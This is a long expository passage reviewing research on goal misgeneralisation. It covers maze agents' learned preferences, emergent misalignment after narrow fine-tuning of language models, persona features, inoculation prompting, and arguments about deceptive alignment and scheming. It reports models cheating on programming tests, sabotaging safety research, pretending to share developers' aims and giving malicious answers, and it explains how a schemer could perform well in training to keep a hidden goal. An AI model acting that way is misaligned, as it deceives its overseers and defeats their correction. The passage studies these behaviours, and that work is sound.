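A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Under this formula, the odds for two choices fix the odds for a third. If an agent chooses A over B and B over C each 75% of the time, or at odds of 3 to 1, it has to choose A over C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If it prefers C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of scores can describe its preferences.

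Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The 89.73% figure excludes near-ties, where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points.

Training did not require such consistency. Without a distractor, the training mazes contained only one object, so the agent never had to choose between objects. An agent that preferred rings to crosses, crosses to plus signs and plus signs to rings could have earned full reward in mazes with only a red cross. A distractor adds only one comparison, between itself and the goal.

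The consistency must therefore come from the agents' inductive bias. One possible explanation is that the network responds separately to each colour and shape, and these responses roughly add up, so its choices roughly fit a set of scores. The result doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally, so it leaves open the objection that the CoinRun agent only responds to visual features.

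### Shape, colour and the order of training

To measure the preference for a feature, such as "red", Brown and Young averaged the scores of all the objects that have it. Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the balance depended on the object. The agent trained only on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained only on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the weakest effect of all the training colours and shapes. The maze walls are also black, and agents with a black goal learned to look for the goal's shape.

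After training on a yellow line, Langosco's maze agent chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simplified version of that maze. They trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem.

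The proposed explanation is that a yellow line appears in both the red and green channels of the picture, so an agent can learn to detect it through either one. An agent that uses the green channel will also respond to a green line, which looks like a preference for shape. Neither experiment establishes a general rule about colour and shape, because the result depends on how the picture encodes the objects and sometimes on the seed.

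The two-stage agents kept preferences from the first stage after training on the second goal. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature earned reward in the second stage. On average across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in matched agents that had never trained on them.

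The results were different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. The shared feature blocked the new one, as in gradient starvation, except that here the dominant feature comes from an earlier stage of training. The training curves suggest that this happens because the agent already pursues a feature of the new goal and has little left to learn. Reward usually dropped when the goal changed and then recovered, but in some cases it didn't drop.

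Reversing the order of the goals could therefore change agents' final preferences. When the goals shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less if the cross was the second goal. The order made little difference when the goals had nothing in common.

### Simulating how preferences form

Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, called *latent variables*, and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

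1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten ones and zeros, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. A red cross has a 1 for "red", a 1 for "cross" and eight zeros.
2. Calculate the object's value, v = φ · Sw, where w is the list of latent variables. The *saliency matrix* S controls how fast the agent learns to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the others.
3. Turn values into choices. The probability of reaching an object is proportional to e^v, and reaching neither object counts as an option with a value of 0.
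4. Simulate each training stage with 100 steps of gradient ascent on w, which raise the probability of reaching the goal. The next stage starts from the final w of the last one.
5. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust S and two other settings to reduce the error.

All the agents share the same settings, so the only information the method uses about each one is its sequence of goals and distractors.

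If p is the probability that the simulated agent reaches a goal with no distractor present, step 4 maximises

$$J=p+\tau\,h(p),\qquad h(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The first term stands for the reward. The second is largest when p is 1/2, so it keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The gradient is

$$\nabla_w J=(1-\tau v)\,p(1-p)\,S^{\top}\varphi$$

It reaches zero when v = 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a final value of about 1.43 and a success rate of about 81%.

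### An illustration with two goals

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose S has no effect, so each feature has its own latent variable. All values start at 0, and training stops when the goal is worth 2. An agent trained on red diamonds then values red and diamond at 1 each.

If its next goal is a red cross, that goal is already worth 1 because it is red. Training has to add only 1 more, which it divides equally between red and cross. The agent ends with 1.5 for red and 0.5 for cross, and diamond stays at 1.

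| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows all three effects from the experiment. The value of diamond persists, the shared colour gets stronger, and cross ends up with half the value it has in the first row. Given a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would reach the diamond first 51% of the time and the cross 31% of the time, although its last goal was a cross. Reversing the training order swaps these figures. In the last row, the goals share no features, so the order doesn't matter.

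The agent in the second row also values its old goal at 2.5 and its new one at 2. It never saw a red diamond in the second stage, so nothing reduced that object's value.

The saliency matrix changes how a goal's value is divided between its features. In the fitted model, starting from zero, training on a red cross puts about 67% of the value on the shape. The shape's share is about 44% for a red diamond and about 87% for a black cross. This agrees with what Brown and Young observed in the real agents.

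### Training as projection

In this model, training on a goal without a distractor can only move w along one direction, Sᵀφ. It stops where φ · Sw = 1/τ. With two latent variables, the points that satisfy this equation form a line, with three they form a plane, and with more they form a *hyperplane*. Starting from w₀, training ends at

$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\varphi\cdot Sw_0}{\|S^{\top}\varphi\|^2}\,S^{\top}\varphi$$

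This is the *projection* of w₀ onto the hyperplane, the point on it closest to w₀. A second stage projects the result onto the hyperplane for the second goal. The formula is slightly idealised because the simulation takes only 100 steps. With a distractor, the updates also lower the value of its features, so w no longer moves in a single direction.

The same thing happens in linear regression. Training a linear model to convergence on one task after another repeatedly projects its weights onto the set of solutions for the current task (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022, *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*). With one example per task, this is the *Kaczmarz method*, an established way to solve systems of equations. In the section on random labels, gradient descent from (2, −1) ended at (3, 1) and kept the part of its starting weights that the training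 example couldn't change. Preferences persist in Brown and Young's model for the same reason.

If two goals share no features and S has no effect, their directions are at right angles, and neither projection changes the other goal's value. If the goals share a feature, the second projection also changes the value of the first goal. Alternating training between red diamonds and red crosses would gradually remove the effect of order, and the values in the illustration would approach 1.33 for red and 0.67 for each shape. Training on both goals at once would give the same result.

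### How well the method predicts

Brown and Young measured the error with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when the predicted and observed probabilities match exactly. The first two columns of the table give the error when they fitted the settings to all the agents and when they held out a quarter of the training histories. The last two give each model's error on a more complicated kind of training than it was fitted to.

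| Model | All agents | Held-out histories | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignores the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Adds values for pairs of features | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.201 | 0.165 |
| No effects between features | 0.177 | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
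| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The lowest error that any model that adds up feature values can reach is 0.125, which requires fitting 2,980 numbers to the agents' observed choices. Latent policy gradients, with 57 fitted numbers, closes 89% of the gap between the error from equal probabilities and that minimum.

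It also predicts the more frequently chosen object in 87.7% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties, compared with 77.3% for the model that uses only the last stage. When Brown and Young ignored the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, these figures fell to 79.0% and 71.7%. The rank correlation between the method's predicted values and the agents' Elo scores was 0.79, and it rose to 0.81 when they subtracted each agent's average from both. They conclude that the method captures an agent's relative preferences somewhat better than the overall level of its values.

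The large gap between the full model and the one that uses only the last stage is good evidence that earlier goals matter. The evidence that order matters is weaker, because ignoring it raises the error on held-out histories by only 0.002, less than the standard error of either figure. Brown and Young accept that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation and that their model may not fully capture its effects.

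One reason may be that few agents had goals for which the order should matter. Only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors had goals that shared exactly one feature, and even for these, the illustration gives fairly similar values for sequential and simultaneous training.

Order matters more in the third test. Order makes no difference for agents with only one stage of training, so the first two models should learn the same settings from them. The difference between 0.185 and 0.202 then comes from how the models combine two stages, and it favours training in sequence. This test is also the most useful for a developer, who would want to predict the effect of a new sequence from simpler ones already tried.

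### From mazes to other systems

Brown and Young used one architecture, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages. Their objects are also unusually easy to describe, because each is a colour combined with a shape. A goal such as "be helpful unless the request is dangerous" has no obvious list of features whose values can be added together.

They trained each agent with a single random seed, arguing that many similar training histories serve much the same purpose as repeated runs. This is reasonable for averages over dozens of agents, but not for the individual agents described above. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that rare seeds can produce very unusual preferences. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

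Studies have found that the effects of early training can persist in language models too. Developers usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model copies example answers, and then use *preference optimisation*, which trains it towards answers that people prefer. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning largely sets a model's stance on topics such as immigration, and that preference optimisation rarely changes it. They attribute this partly to the data, since the preferred and rejected answers often express nearly the same values. When they made the values differ, preference optimisation could change the model's stance.

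In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers from groups with opposing opinions. Swapping the order of two later training stages changed how far the models exaggerated the majority opinion in the data. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed an early preference, while a common form of preference optimisation on balanced data left it almost unchanged. Predicting whether a preference will persist would therefore require knowing the training method as well as the sequence of goals.

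Another limitation is that Brown and Young infer preferences only from behaviour. An agent can touch one object by accident on its way to another. In the smaller mazes that Ramanauskas and Şimşek used, an agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time. Agents that behave alike may also differ in ways that affect later training. In latent policy gradients, however, the same further training has the same effect on the values of any two agents that value every object equally to each other, whatever their histories.

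This assumption can fail in language models, where two models that behave similarly can respond differently to the same further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly trained model on different final sets of 500 million *tokens* (words or word fragments), each about 1% of the amount already used in training. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages and another on text about handling harmful requests. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two copies differed by only about one percentage point on tests of refusal, instruction following and general ability. The same preference optimisation then reduced the first copy's refusal rate for harmful requests by 32.2 points and the second's by 24.0.

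## Language models changed broadly by narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change its answers on subjects that don't appear in the training data. Betley, Tan and colleagues described the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and in a *Nature* article in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a request for programming help with code that had a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a change they named *emergent misalignment*.

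According to Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary, *人工知能* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. One such answer was that AI should enslave humanity.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models trained on secure code didn't show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code in an educational setting, such as a security course. The educational examples contain almost the same code as the examples that produced the effect, so the code alone can't be responsible. The two sets of examples differ in what they imply about the assistant's intentions.

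The 20% figure depends on the scoring method and the choice of questions. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum that excluded garbled text. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the 20% refers to eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

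Training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training on any of these datasets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers to the same questions did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused broad misalignment. Because a reward carries far less information than an example answer, Wang and colleagues suggest that training may draw on something already in the model.

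### Outdated bird names

Harmless data can have equally broad effects. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the assistant named bird species by obsolete 19th-century names. In conversations about other subjects, the model answered as if it were the 19th century. It gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

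Other datasets had similar effects. After learning to use the German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia, the model behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. After learning to name only Israeli dishes, it gave partisan answers to political questions.

Background knowledge can even lead a model to do the opposite of what it was trained to do. One model learned the protective goals of the heroic robot in the later *Terminator* films. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the goals of that film's murderous robot, who is played by the same actor. No training example mentioned this switch.

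The random seed matters here too. In another experiment, the model learned to imitate different US presidents in response to codes that contained each president's number. With some seeds it also imitated presidents missing from the training data, while with others its accuracy on those presidents stayed near chance. The successful runs improved suddenly during the second pass through the data, as in grokking, but their training loss looked similar to that of the other runs.

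### Why the broad change fits the data

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result in Bayesian terms. Let D be the training data, M the model's usual modern persona, H a 19th-century persona on every subject, and B a 19th-century persona only for questions about birds. Then

$$P(D\mid H)\gg P(D\mid M),\qquad P(D\mid H)\approx P(D\mid B)$$

Suppose the modern persona gives an outdated name 1% of the time and each of the others does so 50% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds in favour of H over M by 50, so ten examples multiply them by about 10¹⁷. But the odds between H and B don't change at all:

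$$\frac{P(H\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid H)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(B)}\approx\frac{P(H)}{P(B)}$$

Ten thousand bird names would fit the broad solution and the narrow one equally well, so which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias, which here includes everything it learned in pretraining.

One reason for this bias may be that GPT-4.1's pretraining data included many texts by 19th-century writers and presumably none by people who sound Victorian only when discussing birds. The model already has a representation of a 19th-century writer, and a short fine-tuning run can strengthen that representation more easily than build a new one.

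Training may also favour the broad solution because it requires smaller weight changes. In an experiment on bad medical advice, Turner and colleagues found that a narrow solution needed larger weight changes than a broad one to fit the training data equally well. This resembles Varma's account of grokking. *Follow the Gradient* describes later work by Soligo and colleagues, which also found that the broad solution was more stable and had a lower loss.

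Nadaf measured how a behavioural loss rises as the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model move along directions associated with misaligned personas. The loss grew as the square of the distance, as at an ordinary minimum, and its total curvature was about seven times as high as along random directions. A small movement in these directions therefore has a large effect, which may be part of why so little training is enough to change a model broadly. A flat loss landscape doesn't seem to be the reason.

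### Lower loss and more misalignment

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to teach a model a narrow task without making it broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned several models on different datasets and found that misalignment mostly rose as the loss on the training task fell, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the loss.

They then trained one model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules. Some schedules repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which might have moved training to another minimum. They compared every pair of runs in which one had both a lower loss and a better alignment score than the other. The largest difference in alignment was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on a set of 24 questions, but only about 1.5 to 4 points on sets of 200 or more. The apparently better solutions therefore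 mostly reflected noise from using too few questions.

The experiment doesn't rule out a better solution. It varied only the schedule, for one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues say that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum.

They also tested whether the original model's internal activity on a question could predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. That activity predicted 20–50% of the variance in the fine-tuned model's scores. Fine-tuning tended to change the activity on unrelated questions in the same directions as on the training questions. The more the original model's activity on a test question resembled its activity on the training questions, the more similar the change was.

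The model's answers to unrelated questions therefore depend partly on how it represented those questions before fine-tuning. They also depend on the training data, because the same model goes wrong on different questions after training on different datasets.

### The persona explanation

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of speaker, and fine-tuning on bad examples strengthens its tendency to imitate malicious ones. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence of this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

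1. They compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most.
2. They added each of these features to the original GPT-4o's activity and measured how misaligned its answers became.
3. They kept the ten with the strongest effects and subtracted them from the misaligned models' activity.

Adding these features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The most effective one represented what the researchers call a "toxic persona". Some of the reasoning models they trained also mentioned personas such as a "bad boy" before giving a bad answer.

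Nadaf found persona directions in a model before any harmful fine-tuning by running the same response through it twice, once with instructions that described the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recording the difference in the model's activity. Removing these directions throughout a later fine-tuning run cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers at a rate of up to 45.4%.

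This is strong causal evidence, but removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that training could teach the narrow behaviour without the broad misalignment. The educational control also failed in this model. After training on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version.

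Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by adding single features to aligned models. They traced those features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs based on the same content did. Perhaps the pairs teach the assistant itself to act like a villain, while the documents only teach a model to write about villains.

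### The forgetting explanation

Fine-tuning might instead overwrite earlier safety training and bring back behaviour from pretraining. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60). Overwriting would explain this, because those models had more safety training to lose. But a model that starts with a higher score can also fall further whatever the cause, and they say the pattern may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

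Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on answers from a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment even with the answers readers had rated highest, although the lowest-rated answers caused more. On their two larger sets of questions, the fine-tuned models' scores correlated with those of the pretrained model, but the average correlation was about 0.30, which accounts for only 9% of the variance.

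Forgetting alone can't explain the main result. If any further training erased safety behaviour equally, training on secure code would do as much harm as training on insecure code. Wang and colleagues also repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. This version wasn't generally misaligned at the start, and training on bad advice misaligned it about as much as it did the ordinary version. With reinforcement learning, models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it.

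The two explanations are compatible. Forgetting may account for a general decline after fine-tuning, while the persona explanation accounts better for the difference between good and bad answers to the same questions.

### Doubts about the effect

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Three more showed it with only one of two random seeds. The two consistently misaligned models each had more than 200 billion weights, although training on bad advice has misaligned much smaller models.

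The models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill by step 8 and was still no more misaligned than a copy trained on secure code. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, the models had learned 93% of the skill on average by the last safe checkpoint. This fits the logarithmic pattern, in which halving a small loss adds as much misalignment as halving a large one, even if the model's skill barely improves.

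Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how quickly good data can reverse the change. They trained a 14-billion-weight model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice no longer misaligned it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They did reproduce the original misalignment, so their result mainly casts doubt on claims that it is easy to undo.

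A single misalignment rate can also hide important differences between kinds of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It excludes questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data and tracks capability separately, so that a model doesn't count as misaligned just because it has become less competent.

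One study tested eight models on 13 fine-tuning datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often had very different patterns of behaviour, which makes it harder to treat emergent misalignment as a single change of persona. Fine-tuning on matched datasets of good answers had almost no effect, so neither the test questions nor fine-tuning in general explains the results. The study used only one training seed for each combination of model and dataset, so some differences between patterns may be due to chance.

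### Changing the instruction during training

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that a short instruction in the training prompts can prevent much of the unwanted generalisation. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but answered in English when the instruction was removed.

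They propose that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. If a model gives the next word a probability p, the loss is −log p, and the gradient pushes that word's score up in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose the chance of starting an answer in Spanish is 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The instruction then reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05, so the model learns little, as in gradient starvation.

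The same method works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the effect for three datasets, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A prompt that described the errors in the insecure code also worked, but a very similar prompt that didn't mention errors failed. This may explain the result of the educational control, because a request for insecure teaching examples already gives an innocent reason for the code.

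Inoculation has several limits:

- The change may remain in the model. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment.
- The instruction has to work before training. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions work better when they bring out the unwanted behaviour more strongly. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that they often fail to do so in emergent misalignment experiments, perhaps because the models refuse.
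- Developers have to know which behaviour to name, and few would think to warn a model against becoming Victorian.

### Reward hacking that spreads

Broad misalignment can also develop when nobody supplies bad examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that models could pass by cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested was telling the models that cheating was acceptable during training. The models still cheated, but their other behaviour didn't become misaligned.

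Jose and Stastny reproduced this with a 70-billion-parameter model and 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned in other situations, such as one where they could frame a colleague for misconduct. Models given the instruction also cheated, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat.

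Results from other experiments are mixed. In their replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the instruction. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, reward hacking on real programming tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't cause broad misalignment.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents made no difference, the chance that the four runs with them would have the four highest scores is 1 in 126. The model's stated opinion of reward hacking was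 therefore a misleading guide to how further training would affect it.

### An answer key that always reads A

Models can also learn the wrong rule from correct training data. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning on 1,266 multiple-choice mathematics problems. The correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the same reward by choosing A as by solving the problem. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options in random order.

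Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, chose A for 99% of the test problems and got only 26% right. A copy trained with shuffled options chose A for 33% and got about 67% right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time. Size alone therefore doesn't predict which models learn the shortcut of choosing A.

Many models could still do the mathematics. The table gives the share of test problems in which the model's written reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong option, according to a language model that checked the reasoning.

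| Model | Trained on shuffled options | Trained with A always correct | After further training on shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 11% |

A simpler check, which involved searching the reasoning for the correct number, gave lower figures, such as 19% instead of 66% for the 3B model. The exact rates are uncertain, but the increase was clear with both checks.

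The habit of choosing A sometimes spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average rate of choosing A rose from 27% to 77%. On one ethical question, it chose a harmful option 84% of the time when that option was A and never when it was B, so its choice depended on the option's position rather than its content. After further training on shuffled mathematics problems, two of the model's three runs still chose A for about 84% of the 50 questions.

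Mishra and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. It fits the behavioural definition that Shah and colleagues use for agents, because the reward was correct for every training example but the models consistently followed a different rule when the options moved. Qwen2.5-3B is the clearest example, because it could still reason correctly and a little further training restored its answers. Where a model's reasoning also got worse, some of the failure may be a loss of capability. The insecure-code models don't fit the definition, because their training examples were bad.

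"Always choose A" is a very weak goal, however, because it is a fixed rule that needs no planning. A model that follows it would probably count as a device rather than an agent under the stricter test by Langosco and colleagues.

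## Arguments from inductive bias about the goals of advanced AI

In CoinRun, running to the end of the level earned full reward only because the coin was always there. A more capable system could earn full reward because it understands that it is in training and that training will change it if it performs badly. Many long-term goals would give such a system a reason to perform well. Some researchers conclude that training is likely to produce systems with goals their developers did not intend.

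*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls this possibility *deceptive alignment* and illustrates it with an agent on a small grid. The developers reward the agent for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are five episodes, and training can change the agent only after each of the first two. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its goal with A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three.

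This works only because the agent has a goal that covers later episodes, knows which behaviour training rewards, and expects training to end. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a system a *schemer* if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later.

### The counting argument

Carlsmith sets out the argument with a system that earns reward for collecting gold coins:

1. A system that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. It has to value gold coins, something that almost always comes with them, or the reward itself.
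2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because doing well in training helps it achieve any of them later.
3. So among the possible systems that earn high reward, there are more schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The second premise assumes that scheming is a good strategy. Carlsmith is unsure of this, because training might keep changing a system's goals even while the system performs well.

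He also has doubts about the step from 3 to 4. Suppose Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican restaurant. The chance that Bob eats Chinese food tonight is 91% if he is equally likely to choose any restaurant, but 50% if he is equally likely to choose either cuisine. If he much prefers Mexican food, the number of restaurants hardly matters. Training might likewise favour one whole class of systems over another.

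Training might produce a non-schemer even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber other goals. Carlsmith uses a made-up ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the number of candidates, 100 steps are enough to cancel that majority, and a large training run may have more than a million. But if schemers and non-schemers earn equal reward and the optimiser's inductive biases don't favour either, more steps won't remove the schemers.

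Carlsmith is persuaded by a weaker version, which he calls "hazy". There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a good reason to rule it out. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human system that has coherent goals, understands its situation and has been trained with standard methods on long, realistic tasks.

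### Simplicity

Hubinger and colleagues argue that the more unintended goals there are, the more easily training can find a simple one. A deceptive system can also work out from its surroundings what its developers want, so it doesn't need a complete description of the intended goal built in.

More varied training could rule out some of these rivals, but there may be many. If we measure a goal's complexity by its length in bits, an intended goal of 20 bits has up to about a million shorter rivals, and one of 40 bits has up to about a trillion. But one well-chosen situation can rule out many rivals at once, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

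Carlsmith thinks schemers' advantage in simplicity is probably very small. He mostly measures simplicity by the number of weights a network uses. If a network with a trillion weights uses at most 1% of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most about a million weights on average. But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty, to imitate an honest system. It can use fewer weights only for the *pointer*, the part of the network that makes one of its concepts the goal. Even with 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick one out. At one weight per bit, a schemer therefore needs at most about 50 fewer weights out of a trillion.

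Whether 50 bits is small depends on how training favours simplicity. It is negligible as a share of the network's weights, but if each extra bit halved the chance that training selects a solution, 50 bits would change the odds by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The bound for random networks can fall this fast, but Carlsmith doesn't assume that gradient descent follows such a rule.

The intended goal could also be the simpler one. Developers may want something as simple as collecting gold coins, and concepts that matter throughout training may be the easiest to turn into goals. Without some such effect, the simplicity argument implies that a system trained only on gold coins should end up pursuing hydrogen if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith finds this implausible. Brown and Young's maze experiments also suggest otherwise, since the agents' preferences depended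 heavily on the features of their training goals, but those agents were far too simple to scheme.

### Speed

A schemer has to do extra reasoning. It must work out that good performance serves its goal and keep checking whether it can safely stop pretending. If it sabotages its developers' work, it has to hide that too.

Carlsmith roughly estimates how much extra computation scheming requires. If a network can carry out 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and a schemer uses ten of them to decide to perform well, that decision takes up 0.1% of its computation. Even on his generous assumption that a simpler goal saves a million weights, the saving is only 0.0001% of the network. He concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

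But the two percentages measure different things, and nobody knows how much computation a saved weight is worth in training. Carlsmith himself calls the calculation hazy. A system might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its task, or do it once and store the conclusion. The extra reasoning also takes up a smaller share of the computation in longer tasks, since ten steps out of a million are 0.001%.

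Hubinger and colleagues point out that a penalty on computation could discourage deception but encourage proxy goals. Humans, for example, care directly about food and pain, which is much faster than working out how each action affects the number of their descendants. A child who reasoned that way would have to consider how stubbing a toe affects their chances of reproducing twenty years later before deciding to avoid it.

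### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. A network must learn a fairly specific function to do well on new inputs, whereas one that has memorised its training data can do anything on them. More functions memorise the data than generalise from it, so by this reasoning training should produce a network that memorises.

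Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. If training picked one of these at random, each new answer would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right. In practice, networks learn to answer new sums correctly. The poisoned networks in the volume experiments show that networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new inputs, so an inability to represent such functions doesn't explain this success.

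Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities it gives depend on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and we want the probability that a cube's side is under half a metre. The answer is 1/2 if we treat all lengths as equally likely, but 1/8 if we treat all volumes as equally likely.

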